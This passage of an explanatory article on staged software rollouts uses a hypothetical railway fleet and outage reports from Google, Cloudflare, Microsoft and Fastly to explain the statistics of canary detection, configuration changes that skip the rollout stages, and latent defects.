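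Jumping from 5% to 100% of the fleet skips the 25% stage, which can reveal slow faults and excess load. Suppose version 8 contacts the central fare server four times per ticket instead of once, as version 7 did, and the server can handle twice its normal traffic. With 5% of machines on version 8, traffic rises by 15%, which is easy to overlook. At 25%, it rises by 75%, which is a clear warning while the server still works. At 100%, traffic reaches four times its normal level and the server fails.

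Old and new versions must also work together, because a staged rollout keeps both in service for days. If version 8 records purchases in a format that version 7 can't read, a passenger who buys a ticket at a machine running version 8 gets an error when asking for a refund at one running version 7. The error appears on version 7, so comparing the two groups makes version 8 look better. Amazon tests compatibility before production by running one machine with the new code among machines with the old code for 30 minutes to an hour.

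The same format would make a rollback dangerous, since version 7 would have to read everything version 8 had written. The usual solution is to split the change into two releases. The railway first installs a version that can read both formats but still writes the old one. Once every machine has it, a second release starts writing the new format. If that release fails, the railway can return to the first release, which can read both. A rollback can't restore deleted data, so the railway would have to keep the old records until the last bake time had passed.

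## How rare a fault a canary can detect

Suppose each of the railway's ticket machines makes 200 sales a day, so the 100 canary machines handle 20,000 sales a day and the whole fleet handles two million. If version 8 can't start, the canary machines will reveal it within minutes. But they may run for a day without a failure if the fault affects only one sale in 10,000.

### Faults that strike at random

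Let p be the probability that a fault strikes in any one use, and n the number of uses. A single use escapes the fault with probability 1 − p. If the uses are independent, all n escape it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing the fault at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For p = 1/10,000 and n = 20,000, the chance of at least one failure is 86%, so about one canary in seven would get through its first day without a failure.

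To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault, the railway needs (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so n ≈ 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Detecting a fault that affects 1 sale in 10,000 takes about 30,000 sales, or a day and a half. The fault occurs three times on average in that many sales, but there is still a 5% chance that it doesn't occur at all.

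Only the 3 in 3/p changes with the level of confidence, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* explains for small medical trials. A 99% chance of seeing the fault at least once takes 4.6/p uses, or 46,000 sales. If the railway's software stops a rollout only after five failures, a 95% chance of stopping takes about 9.2/p uses, or 92,000 sales.

Drug researchers use the rule in reverse. If none of n patients has a particular side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. If the railway sees no failures in a day of 20,000 canary sales, it can be 95% confident that fewer than one sale in about 6,700 fails, which could still mean 300 failures a day across the fleet.

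*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see "no events" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. The same question applies to a canary, because n should count only the uses in which the railway would have noticed the fault. If monitoring detects only one wrong price in ten, the railway needs 300,000 sales instead of 30,000 to find a fault that misprices 1 sale in 10,000. The same difficulty applies to rare bad answers from an AI model.

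Later stages can find rarer faults because they handle more sales. On the railway's schedule of 100, 500 and 2,500 machines, version 8 handles about 320,000 sales before it reaches the whole fleet. That gives a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects about 1 in 107,000 sales, though most of the 320,000 sales come from the 2,500-machine stage.

### Faults that raise an existing error rate

Suppose every sale is a card payment, and 1.0% of payments fail under version 7 because of mistyped PINs and lost connections. The failure rate under version 8 is 1.1%. A single failed payment can no longer show whether version 8 is at fault, so the railway has to compare the two rates.

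It must first choose a significance level and a power. The significance level is the chance of a false alarm when the versions are equally good, commonly 5%. The power is the chance of detecting a real rise of a given size, commonly 80%. Schultzberg (2026), in *A closed-form sample size correction for always-valid inference with optional stopping*, gives a standard formula for the amount of data needed. For error rates in two groups of equal size, it becomes

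n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of uses in each group, p₁ is the old error rate (0.010) and p₂ is the new one (0.011). Both a and b are distances on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations, with a = 1.96 for a 5% significance level that counts differences in both directions and b = 0.84 for 80% power. Each p(1 − p) is the variance, which measures how much chance variation one use adds. The result is about 163,000 payments in each group.

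With that many payments, the railway expects 1,630 failures under version 7 and 1,793 under version 8, a gap of 163. The standard deviation of the gap is about 58, so the expected gap is 2.8 standard deviations. The threshold for an alarm is 1.96 standard deviations. The expected gap exceeds this by 0.84 standard deviations, so the actual gap passes the threshold four times in five.

The canary would take eight days to handle 163,000 payments. If the control group is 99 times as large as the canary, chance variation in the control group hardly matters, and the canary needs only about 86,000 payments, or just over four days. The size of the rise matters much more, because the number of payments needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the difference. Detecting a rise from 1.0% to 2.0% takes about 2,300 payments in each group, while detecting a rise from 1.0% to 1.05% takes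 about 637,000.

Small canaries therefore can't support every check. KL and colleagues found that some of Meta's checks covered so few machines that their results crossed the limits at random. Engineers there can set the system to skip such checks in the smallest stages.

Separating errors by cause makes a rare fault easier to detect. If the extra 0.1% of payments failed with a message that version 7 never produces, the rule of three would apply, and 3,000 payments would be enough. Gandalf, the Azure monitoring system, groups error messages by their text so that one fault isn't hidden among others with the same error code. Li and colleagues trace one of the two problems Gandalf missed to a component that reported generic timeouts instead of specific errors.

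### Checking the results repeatedly

The 5% false alarm rate holds only if the railway decides on n in advance and tests once. Operators want to test every few minutes so that they can stop a bad release early, but each extra test is another opportunity for random variation to push the difference over the threshold. When the two versions are identical, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14% with five evenly spaced tests, 19% with ten and 32% with fifty. If the testing never stops, a false alarm is certain eventually.

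A sequential test uses a higher threshold, chosen so that the false alarm rate for all the checks together stays at 5%. One threshold that Schultzberg describes is

√(6.35 + ln(n/m))

standard deviations, where n is the number of uses so far and m the number at the first check. It starts at 2.5 and reaches 3.3 once the data have grown a hundredfold. The railway can check as often as it likes and stop as soon as the difference crosses the threshold.

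These tests take longer than a fixed-sample test when the fault is small. Schultzberg estimates that they need a planned total of two to three times the fixed sample, or roughly 330,000 to 490,000 payments in each group. They detect a serious fault much sooner. Schultzberg also gives a formula for planning the total without simulations. For 713 metrics from experiments on Spotify's platform, the formula's totals were a median of 9.5% lower than those from a common rule of thumb. The formula becomes less reliable when the normal error rate is 1% or lower, which limits its use for canaries because many healthy services have error rates in that range.

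*Let Them Peek* (2026) proposes a group sequential test, which medical trials have long used to check results before a trial ends. At each check, the method estimates the probability that the full test would succeed, and the final check keeps its ordinary threshold. The method also accounts for the similarity between successive measurements, which together provide less information than the same number of independent measurements would.

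Netflix uses sequential tests when it releases new versions of its app to a randomly chosen canary group. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) describes one such test, based on counts of errors and other events. If each version runs on half of the devices and both are equally reliable, the next error is equally likely to come from either version. Too many errors from the new version therefore indicate a fault. The same test can detect a drop in good events, such as successful playback starts.

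Netflix also measures how long a stream takes to start. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) shows that a canary test on this delay finishes sooner if the analysis first removes variation that is predictable from other information about the users. The required sample size n is proportional to the variance, so removing half the variance halves n. Other Netflix tests compare the whole distribution of a measurement, which can reveal that the slowest starts have become slower even if the average hasn't changed.

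A sequential test can also control the stages of a rollout. In *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019), a test runs throughout the rollout, and algorithms use its results to expand the release, keep it at its current stage or revert it.

### Faults that need time to develop

Suppose version 8 has a memory leak (it keeps claiming memory and never releases it), and every machine running it crashes after five days. No machine crashes during a one-day stage, whether the stage has 100 machines or all 10,000. On that first day, p in the detection formula is zero, so no value of n is large enough.

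A larger canary helps if some machines fail earlier than others. An app that leaks memory, for example, may crash one device within minutes and another after hours. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (Lindon and Kallus, 2026) develops a sequential test for such delayed failures and applies it to out-of-memory crashes. Some earlier sequential tests assumed that the ratio between the two versions' crash rates stays constant, but with a leak the risk of a crash grows the longer the app runs.

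Lindon and Kallus instead estimate how many devices would have crashed by now if every device in the test had the new version. When half the devices are on each version, each observed crash counts as two. They make the same estimate for the old version and compare the two. In data from a real canary test, the method detected an increase in crashes almost immediately, presumably because of the devices that failed first, but one release doesn't show how often the method would catch a leak. The estimate also covers only the time so far. In the simulated data that Lindon and Kallus used to check the method, one version looked better early on, but the other did better in the end.

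Leaks in large services can be much slower. *RESIN* (Lou, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which describes Azure's system for finding leaks, reports that leaks in production usually last days, weeks or even months, because testing and deployment checks tend to catch the fast ones. One leak was introduced by a fix for another fault. The fixed program checked a settings file for changes every five seconds, and each check left an object in the operating system's memory, adding about 17,000 a day. The program's own memory use was not high, so monitoring that program alone would not have revealed the leak.

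RESIN compares the memory use of the same component across many machines, because differences in their workloads tend to cancel out. It reports about 24 leaks a month. Within a year, unexpected restarts of customers' virtual machines from lack of memory fell by a factor of 41. Better detection accounts for only part of the drop, because RESIN also repairs leaks automatically.

The railway could find the leak sooner by measuring memory instead of waiting for a crash. If a machine has 10 GB free and version 8 leaks 2 GB a day, the loss is visible on the first day. A website operator could also send the canary several times its usual traffic. That speeds up a leak that grows with each request, but not one that depends on a timer, like the one in Azure.

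Some faults seem slow to appear only because the use that triggers them is rare. In one case from Li and colleagues, isolated failures accumulated without a spike, and Gandalf detected the fault more than 32 hours after the deployment. They explain that such faults usually appear only after a particular action, such as opening a certain folder.

The canary can still give a warning when a leak takes longer to crash a machine than the rollout takes to finish. On the railway's schedule, a leak that takes five days to cause a crash would bring down the canary machines at hour 120 and the last group at hour 168, which leaves two days to roll back or restart the rest. If a date or another shared trigger caused the crash, all the machines would fail at once, leaving no time to act.

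### Faults on one type of machine

A canary chosen at random may not include the machines that would fail. If 1% of ticket machines have an old printer, a canary of 100 machines has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of including none of them. If it includes one, and that machine makes 200 sales a day, the canary would have to run for 150 days to have a 95% chance of detecting a fault that strikes one in 10,000 sales on the old printer.

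In a stratified canary, the operator takes a set number of machines from each important type, or stratum. If 20 of the 100 canary machines have the old printer, the canary needs seven and a half days to detect the same fault.

The railway should also compare machines of the same kind. Suppose version 8 spoils an extra 10% of tickets on old printers. If those printers make up 1% of the canary, the overall error rate rises from 1.0% to 1.1%, and the railway needs 163,000 sales in each group to detect the rise. If it compares only machines with old printers, it needs roughly 100 sales in each group.

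Li and colleagues list compatibility problems of this kind among the faults that Gandalf caught most often. Typically, engineers had tested an update with the latest hardware or software, but some servers in the fleet had older versions. Gandalf records the hardware type with each fault, so engineers can see whether a problem affects only one type.

An operator can't stratify by everything, because eight hardware types, six regions and three operating systems make 144 combinations, and observing 30,000 uses of each would take 4.3 million uses. At a 5% significance level, 144 separate tests of a harmless release would also produce about seven false alarms. Spotify's platform uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With 144 comparisons, each would need about two and a half times as much data. Past failures are a reasonable guide to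 which strata are worth testing separately. For faults that depend on a region's own settings, like the one in southern France, the operator needs a small first stage in each region.

The table shows these results for the railway's canary, which has 100 machines and handles 20,000 sales a day. The figures for the random faults are based on a 95% chance of at least one failure.

| Fault | Uses needed | Time needed |
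|---|---|---|
| Crash at every start | 1 start | Minutes |
| New error on 1 sale in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 1.5 days |
| Error rate rises from 1.0% to 1.1% (single test, 80% power) | About 163,000 in each group | About 8 days |
| Memory leak that crashes every machine after five days | No number is enough before then | 5 days, or less if the railway measures memory |
| Error on 1 sale in 10,000, only with an old printer | About 30,000 with that printer | 150 days with one such machine, 7.5 days with 20 |

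## Configuration and data changes that bypass the stages

A canary can only reveal faults in changes that reach it before the rest of the fleet. Many companies release programs in stages over hours or days, but send settings and data to every machine within seconds. Cloudflare did this with a firewall rule in 2019, and CrowdStrike did it with a data file in 2024. Large outages at Google and Cloudflare in 2025 began the same way.

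One reason configuration changes bypass the stages is that customers expect their own settings to take effect at once. Cloudflare's repair plan, *Code Orange* (December 2025), explains that when a customer adds a security rule or a DNS record (an entry that tells browsers where to find a website), the Quicksilver system takes the change to 90% of the company's servers within seconds. Cloudflare's own teams also sent their settings through Quicksilver, so those changes spread just as fast even when speed was unnecessary. Another reason is that some data has to be the same everywhere. For example, if a customer may make a million requests a day worldwide, every region needs to apply the same limit.

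A new setting can trigger a dormant fault in software that a staged rollout has already installed on every machine, as the railway's longer fare list did. It may also seem less risky than a new program, since it only changes a value.

### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Before Google's cloud services act on a request from a customer's software, a program called Service Control checks that the customer has permission and is within its quota. Each region runs its own copies of the program and has its own database of policies. According to Google's incident report, reprinted by its customer Ventrata in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), Google added new quota checks to Service Control on 29 May 2025 and released them region by region. The new code would crash if a value was missing, but it ran only if a policy called for it. No policy did yet, so the release passed in every region.

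Two weeks later, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, Google added a policy that mistakenly contained some blank fields. Because quotas apply worldwide, the databases copied the policy to every region within seconds. Service Control read the blank fields and crashed in every region, and again each time it restarted. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* reports that the outage affected companies including OpenAI, Shopify, Mailchimp and Cloudflare, which lost its customer dashboard and several other services.

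Google had rolled out the code in stages, but not the policy. If it had sent the policy to one region first, Service Control would have crashed there almost immediately. Engineers were working on the problem within two minutes, so they could have kept the policy out of the other regions.

Google argues that a feature flag would also have exposed the fault in testing, but that depends on whether the policy arrived before the new checks were turned on. If the policy had arrived first, turning on the checks in one region would have crashed only that region. If Google had already turned them on everywhere, the checks would have passed every stage again, and every region would still have crashed on 12 June.

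Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes and used a built-in emergency switch to turn off the new checks everywhere within 40. Some large regions took longer to recover, up to 2 hours and 40 minutes, because so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database.

Google promised to send out global data incrementally, with enough time to detect problems, even where the business wants every location updated at once. Google Cloud (2026) reports that eight months later, on 27 February 2026, another configuration change, this time to a safety filter, disrupted its Gemini AI models for nearly two hours. Several generations of the models returned errors at the same time because they all used that filter. Google then promised mandatory checkpoints in its rollouts, which suggests that such checks had been missing or optional.

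### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Many Cloudflare customers want to block bots, the automated programs that visit websites. A machine-learning model gives each request a score that indicates whether it comes from a bot. It uses the traits listed in a "feature file". Attackers keep changing their methods, so Cloudflare generates a new file every five minutes and sends it to every server.

Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to a change in database permissions. The query that produces the feature file listed the columns of a table without specifying the database. This was harmless while the query had access to only one database. At 11:05 UTC on 18 November, Cloudflare began to introduce permissions that gave the query access to a second one, so the file now contained duplicate entries. The model normally used about 60 features, and the server software had reserved memory for 200. The new file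 exceeded that limit, and the program that handles web traffic failed when it read the file.

Customers saw the first errors at 11:28. An older version of the program, which still served some customers, kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Websites that blocked bots therefore blocked people too. A canary that monitored only crashes and errors would have missed the incorrect scores.

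Cloudflare was changing the permissions gradually, one part of the database cluster at a time, which made the failure more confusing. Every five minutes, the query ran on either a changed or an unchanged part of the cluster and produced a bad file or a good one. Both kinds went to every server, so the whole network failed, recovered and failed again. Engineers suspected an attack, especially since Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, happened to go down at the same time. They stopped the bad files at 14:24, and most traffic had recovered by 14:30. Cloudflare called it the company's worst outage since 2019.

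Changing the database gradually did not protect the network, because even one changed part could produce a file that went to every server. Stages limit damage only if a change's effects stay within them. Cloudflare needed to stage the feature file itself. If each new file had gone to 1% of servers first, a bad one would have broken those servers as soon as they read it, while the rest continued with the previous file.

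Cloudflare couldn't have spent hours checking each version of its bot-detection file, because it replaces the file every five minutes. But its first automatic test detected the real failure within three minutes, so even a check at that speed would have finished before the next file was due. The drawback would have been bot detection that was a few minutes out of date.

### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

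Less than three weeks later, Cloudflare was protecting its customers from a critical flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Cloudflare's firewall holds the content of each request in memory while checking it for attacks. To cover more of the websites at risk, the company began raising the limit on that content from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte, and it released this change in stages.

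During the rollout, engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size. Cloudflare (2025) explains that nobody needed the tool at the time and that it did not affect customers' traffic, so the engineers turned it off. They used a kill switch, a setting that quickly disables a misbehaving rule. The change went out at 08:47 UTC through the global configuration system, which has no stages, and reached the whole network within about a minute.

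The test tool depended on a rule that told the firewall to evaluate a second set of rules. Cloudflare turned that rule off with its kill switch, which it had never used on a rule of that kind. The older version of its traffic program correctly skipped the second set, but then looked for the results, found none and returned an error. The bug had been in the code for years. It affected websites that used both the older program and Cloudflare's managed firewall rules. These sites accounted for about 28% of the company's HTTP traffic, and almost every request to them failed until Cloudflare reversed the change about 25 minutes later.

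Cloudflare raised the limit in stages even though that change was urgent, but it turned off the tool on every server at once when it could have waited. It could probably have turned off the tool in the same stages, since the tool still worked on servers with the old limit. If the first stage had been 1% of servers with a typical mix of websites, about 0.28% of traffic would have failed. If Cloudflare had monitored the canary separately, it might have noticed the failure about as quickly as in the real outage, when automatic alerts came within three minutes. The canary would also have needed to include the older program and customers with the managed rules, just as the railway's canary needs machines with old printers.

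After the November outage, Cloudflare planned to add more global kill switches. These are valuable in an emergency, and Google used a similar switch to end its June outage. But engineers use some of them so rarely that flipping one may run code for the first time.

### When the rollout system itself fails

Even when every change is staged, the system that controls the stages can fail. Microsoft stages code and configuration changes to Azure over more than a week, but in September 2020 one of its rollout systems sent an update to every ring at once.

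The update was for Azure Active Directory, the service that checks who is signing in to Microsoft's products and many other companies' applications. It contained a fault that made part of the service crash at startup. Microsoft meant the update for a test ring without customer data, where the fault would have been obvious and harmless. But according to Microsoft's root cause analysis, *RCA* (2020), a latent defect kept the rollout system from correctly reading which ring the update was for, so the system sent it to all five rings, which normally receive a change over several days.

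The failures began at 21:25 UTC on 28 September. During the outage, only 17% of sign-in attempts in the Americas succeeded, compared with 81% in Europe. People who had already signed in were less likely to notice.

Monitoring detected the problem within five minutes, but the automatic rollback failed too, because the defect had corrupted the data describing the deployment, which the rollback system needed. Engineers had to bypass the system and change the settings by hand, finishing at 23:59. Sign-ins were back to normal for most customers by 00:23, almost three hours after the failures began.

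Microsoft fixed the defect, gave the rollback system a way to restore the last working copy of its data and held more rollback drills. It also promised further protections for the rollout system, but these were still incomplete in March 2021, when a fault in the process for replacing cryptographic keys caused another sign-in outage. The outage lasted about two hours, according to The Stack, a technology news site. Microsoft told customers in its *Notification* that it expected the finished protections to prevent both kinds of failure. Similarly, in December 2025 Cloudflare had announced repairs after its November outage but had not finished them.

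### Code Orange and Snapstone

On 19 December 2025, Cloudflare announced "Fail Small", a "Code Orange" program, which is its term for work that takes priority over everything else. The main goal was to introduce controlled rollouts for any configuration change that reaches the network, with a deadline of the end of March 2026. The program also covered safer failure behaviour and emergency access.

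The model was health-mediated deployment, Cloudflare's name for the automated staged rollouts it already used for its software. The team that owns a service decides in advance how a release should proceed, which measurements show success or failure, and what to do if the release fails.

Cloudflare's teams could already release configuration changes gradually, but it took a lot of work, and they did it inconsistently. Cloudflare therefore built Snapstone, which bundles a configuration change into a package and releases it gradually, with monitoring and automatic rollback. Each team chooses what goes into a package, which could be a data file like the one that failed in November or a switch like the one that failed in December.

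On 1 May 2026, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) declared the program complete, about a month after the deadline. The company expects that a repeat of the November change would now fail at an early stage and affect only a small percentage of traffic. That is plausible because the bad file broke servers as soon as they read it.

However, the result seems narrower than the original goal. Cloudflare writes that it no longer sends configuration changes instantly to products that handle customer traffic, but it also writes that internal changes go out progressively "in most cases" and doesn't list the exceptions. Snapstone also depends on people recognising which kinds of change are dangerous and adding them to the system. Before 5 December, people probably wouldn't have seen the switch for an internal test tool as dangerous.

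### The outage of 20 February 2026

The Code Orange program caused an outage of its own before it was complete. Some Cloudflare customers bring their own internet addresses, and Cloudflare announces to other networks that it can deliver traffic to those addresses. If it withdraws an announcement, the customer's services can become unreachable. Removing addresses at a customer's request was a risky manual job, so Cloudflare automated it as part of Code Orange.

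*Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a cleanup task that was supposed to query a central database for address blocks awaiting deletion. The request included the label for that category but no value after it. The database software treated the empty value as a missing label and returned every block, and the task began to delete them all. Microsoft's rollout system failed in a similar way in 2020, when it could not read which ring to use and targeted all of them.

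The task started at 17:56 UTC, ten minutes after Cloudflare had finished releasing the code that contained it. By the time an engineer stopped it at 18:46, it had withdrawn about 1,100 of the 4,306 address blocks that customers had brought. At that rate, it would have withdrawn all of them in about three and a quarter hours. The incident lasted 6 hours and 7 minutes. Many customers could restore their addresses themselves, but engineers had to restore the settings that linked about 300 of the blocks to Cloudflare's services.

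Tuber and Trumic note that the outage didn't reach every customer because the task worked through the list instead of changing everything at once. But this was not a staged rollout, because the task didn't require a passing health check before moving to the next block, and it continued until a person intervened.

Staging the program by server would not have been enough either, because one copy could change the central database for every customer. Cloudflare needed to stage the deletions by customer. It planned to take snapshots of the database and release each one gradually, with automatic checks, and to add a circuit breaker that would stop the process if too many addresses disappeared too quickly. The snapshot system was under development but not yet in use. Hochstein, who writes about software reliability, considers this kind of exposure unavoidable in his commentary *Quick takes on Feb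 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026), because a known risk remains until its repair is ready.

Cloudflare's claim in May covered only the November and December outages, so it doesn't show that a repeat of February's failure would stay small. The February outage doesn't disprove the claim either, since it happened ten weeks before Cloudflare made it.

Later incidents seem to have been more limited. IsDown's *POST requests not succeeding* (2026) records a nearly two-hour problem on 17 July in which some customers' websites did not correctly receive data that visitors submitted. Outages.live's *Cloudflare Dashboard and Cloudflare API service issues* (2026) records a partial outage on 26 November that affected the tools customers use to manage their settings, but not the delivery of stored files or the security features. It isn't clear whether configuration changes caused either incident.

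The total number of incidents has hardly changed. Pingoru's *Cloudflare Outage History* (2026) counts 90 in April 2026 and 92 in September. These totals include many minor problems, so they are a poor measure of the risk of a global failure. The absence of a global failure since May is also weak evidence, because Cloudflare had gone more than six years without one before November 2025, even though it was sending configuration everywhere in seconds. A count of the bad configuration changes Snapstone has stopped at an early stage, like the figures Meta published for its deployments, would be better evidence.

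### The case for instant changes

Speed helps when a company is responding to an attack. While a new firewall rule is on only 1% of servers, attackers can still reach websites through the other 99%. Staging the reversal of a bad change can also prolong an outage.

Customers have similar reasons to want their own settings applied immediately. An online shop that blocks an attacker needs the block to work everywhere, and a mistake in its settings usually harms only that shop. On 25 November 2026, some customers' firewall updates were slow to take effect, and Cloudflare treated the delay as an incident, according to outages.live's *Firewall Configuration Delay* (2026).

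Cloudflare wrote in its December 2025 plan that near-instant changes are often useful but "rarely necessary". The faulty policy, file and switch of 2025 all caused failures within minutes of reaching the servers, so even a five-minute first stage could have exposed the faults. For most changes, a five-minute delay does little harm. For an urgent security rule, the company can shorten the stages without skipping them.

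This reply is weaker for customers' own settings. If a customer's block took effect in only some cities at first, an attacker could get around it, and customers make far too many changes for engineers to plan a rollout for each one. But even a correct setting from one customer can trigger a hidden bug in software that serves many others. If customers' settings continue to take effect instantly, the software has to handle unexpected ones safely.

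Routine changes also tend to go out by the fast route meant for emergencies, as Cloudflare's firewall rule did in July 2019. In December 2025, Cloudflare's standard procedure again used the fast route to turn off a test tool, which was not urgent either. If gradual release is the default, as Cloudflare intends with Snapstone, someone has to decide that a particular change is urgent enough to skip the stages.

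## Latent defects that fire everywhere on a shared condition

A change can pass every stage of a rollout and still leave the whole fleet exposed, as happened with the railway's leap-year fault. The six-week rollout finished cleanly because the fault appeared only on the 366th day of a year, and the rollout didn't include that day.

### The chance that the trigger comes during the rollout

The basic detection formula, 1 − (1 − p)^n, assumes that a fault can strike in any use. A latent defect can strike only when its trigger is present. Let q be the probability that the trigger occurs while the operator is watching the rollout. Now p is the probability that a use fails once the trigger is present, and n is the number of canary uses during that time. The chance of detection becomes

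q × [1 − (1 − p)^n]

The part in brackets is never more than 1, so the chance of detection can never exceed q, however many machines are in the canary.

Suppose version 8 has a fault that can appear on only one day of the year, and the railway doesn't know which. A seven-day stage has a 7/365 chance of including that day, so q is about 1.9%. Suppose the fault spoils one sale in 10,000 on that day. The 100 canary machines handle 20,000 sales a day, which makes the part in brackets 86% and the chance of detection 1.7%. That chance rises to 1.9% with 1,000 canary machines and stays at 1.9% with all 10,000.

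Adding machines to a canary does little to expose a date-triggered defect because all the machines reach the date together. If each machine instead crashed once a year on its own random day, a canary of 100 machines would have an 86% chance of at least one crash in a given week.

Some triggers come at random instead of on a fixed date. If a trigger comes once every D days on average, a rollout of T days has q = 1 − e^(−T/D). For a trigger that comes about every four months (D = 120), a one-week rollout has q = 5.7%. Reaching 95% takes a rollout three times as long as the average interval, or almost a year, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three.

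A clean rollout is therefore weak evidence that a release has no latent defect. If one release in 100 contains a defect with a q of 1.9%, a clean week lowers the chance that a given release contains one from 1% to only 0.98%. For an equally common fault that the canary would catch 99 times in 100, a clean week lowers the chance from 1% to 0.01%.

Cautious timing can even make q smaller. If the railway releases nothing in the weeks before Christmas, when a failure would do the most harm, q is zero for a fault that only Christmas crowds can trigger.

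### Microsoft 365, 12 and 13 November 2026

On 12 November 2026, most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, lost access to their mailboxes. The outage lasted from 16:20 UTC to 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, a summary of Microsoft's final report. *Microsoft's Outlook is back, and it brought 18 hours of mail* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Exchange traffic ran 85% below normal for nearly 18 hours, then 19% above normal as the queued messages arrived. Other Microsoft services that rely on Exchange also had problems.

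Connections to Exchange Online pass through a group of gateway servers. In July, Microsoft installed a Windows update made specifically for those servers. The update passed its load tests and then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble, according to the company's preliminary report as described in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026).

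The update contained a defect that caused lock contention. A lock lets only one task at a time use something that many tasks share, such as a list in memory, and contention means that many tasks are waiting for the lock at once. A server with more processor cores runs more tasks at the same time, so more of them can be waiting for the same lock, and contention may affect a powerful machine more than a weak one. On Microsoft's gateway servers, the contention used up processor capacity and memory until they stopped responding.

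Microsoft's load tests missed the defect because they mostly used weaker machines with fewer cores. The worldwide release included the more powerful machines, but for three months they never had enough traffic to trigger the defect.

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the final report of 20 November, lists three conditions that coincided on 12 November. Planned maintenance had reduced the number of working servers, traffic from Teams (Microsoft's chat and meeting service) had moved to the Exchange gateways, and North American use was at its daily peak. The preliminary report had put the missing capacity at nearly 14% and attributed it to an unrelated fault. Microsoft considers the combination of the three conditions normal and writes that it would have caused no disruption without the defect. The outage is therefore a clear case of a latent defect, since it could happen without anyone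 making a new mistake in November.

According to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), a routine, automatic step had moved the Teams traffic about 15 hours before the outage. The servers handled the load until the peak of American business hours. Then some of them locked up, and the system, as designed, sent their traffic to the servers that still worked.

Rerouting traffic is a good response to an independent fault, because the other machines can carry the extra load. In Microsoft's outage, rerouting spread the trigger to the remaining servers. If 100 servers share traffic equally and 14 go out of service, each of the other 86 carries 16% more than usual. Each remaining server carries twice its usual load once 50 have stopped, and five times its usual load once 80 have stopped. More than 80% of Microsoft's gateway servers stopped responding in under two hours.

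Barriers between regions should have contained the failure but didn't. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm*, counts this among the main causes. Exchange Online also had no other route to its users. Microsoft told customers that the service can't switch away from this gateway "for scale reasons".

Restarting the servers didn't help at first, because the waiting traffic overwhelmed each one as soon as it came back. Microsoft's automatic recovery was not designed for a failure of this size. Engineers wrote an update that returned the affected Windows code to its earlier behaviour. They began installing it at 07:20 UTC on Friday, 15 hours into the outage, and brought the servers back in batches, starting with Asia Pacific and then Europe.

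### Fastly, 8 June 2021

Fastly runs a content delivery network, a set of servers around the world that keep copies of websites' content close to visitors. On 8 June 2021, a customer changed a setting, and within a minute 85% of Fastly's network was returning errors. Fortune (2021) lists Amazon, Reddit, Spotify, the BBC and the New York Times among the sites that went down.

Rockwell writes in Fastly's *Summary of June 8 outage* that the customer's setting was valid, but it met the specific conditions for a bug in software that Fastly had started to deploy on 12 May. No customer's settings had met those conditions for almost four weeks, so the new software had looked healthy. This is the mixed case again, except that the later change came from a customer.

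Fastly's monitoring detected the failure at 09:48 UTC, one minute after it began. Engineers took another 39 minutes to find which customer's setting was responsible. After they disabled it, services began to recover at 10:36, and 95% of the network was working normally within 49 minutes. The bug itself remained, and Fastly did not begin deploying a permanent fix until 17:25, almost seven hours after recovery began.

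### Why rollback fails for old defects

Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive responsible for Copilot, agents and platform, attributed the slow recovery to the bug being several months old. Constantin quotes him as writing that Microsoft's normal rollback, flighting and feature flags were therefore "unable to quickly revert the change". Flighting is Microsoft's word for releasing a change to selected groups first, so his statement covers most of the tools of a staged rollout.

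Lamanna gave no further detail, but these tools work badly on old defects for general reasons. Suppose the railway releases a version every month and the fault arrived with version 8. If the machines are running version 12 when the trigger comes, rolling back to version 11 won't help because it has the fault too. The railway would have to return to version 7, which would also undo every security fix since then and might leave newer data unreadable.

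Feature flags have a similar limit, because a flag helps only if engineers put one around the faulty code and left it in place. They often remove a flag once the new code has run safely for a while, because old flags make a program harder to understand. In June 2025, Google still had a switch for its faulty quota checks, which were only two weeks old.

An old defect is also harder to find. Monitoring systems and engineers both look for a recent change that could have caused the failure. Even the slower of Gandalf's two analyses covered only 30 days, so it would not have linked a failure in November to an update from July.

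Fastly's defect was also weeks old, but the company recovered in less than an hour because its engineers removed the trigger and left the defect for later. This works only when the operator can remove the trigger. Microsoft couldn't, because its trigger was the load from the American working day. It brought servers back in batches, presumably to keep the load on each one below the level that locked it up.

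### Clock, load, input and expiry

Fleet-wide failures have roughly four kinds of trigger, which differ in why the copies fail together and what ends the failure.

A **clock** trigger is a date or time that every machine reaches at once. Many of Microsoft's 30-gigabyte Zune music players froze on 31 December 2008, the 366th day of a leap year, because of a fault in the code for their internal clock. The players had no common server, but their clocks all reached that date together. They worked again the next day.

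With a **load** trigger, the copies fail because each has too much to do, as Microsoft's gateway servers did.

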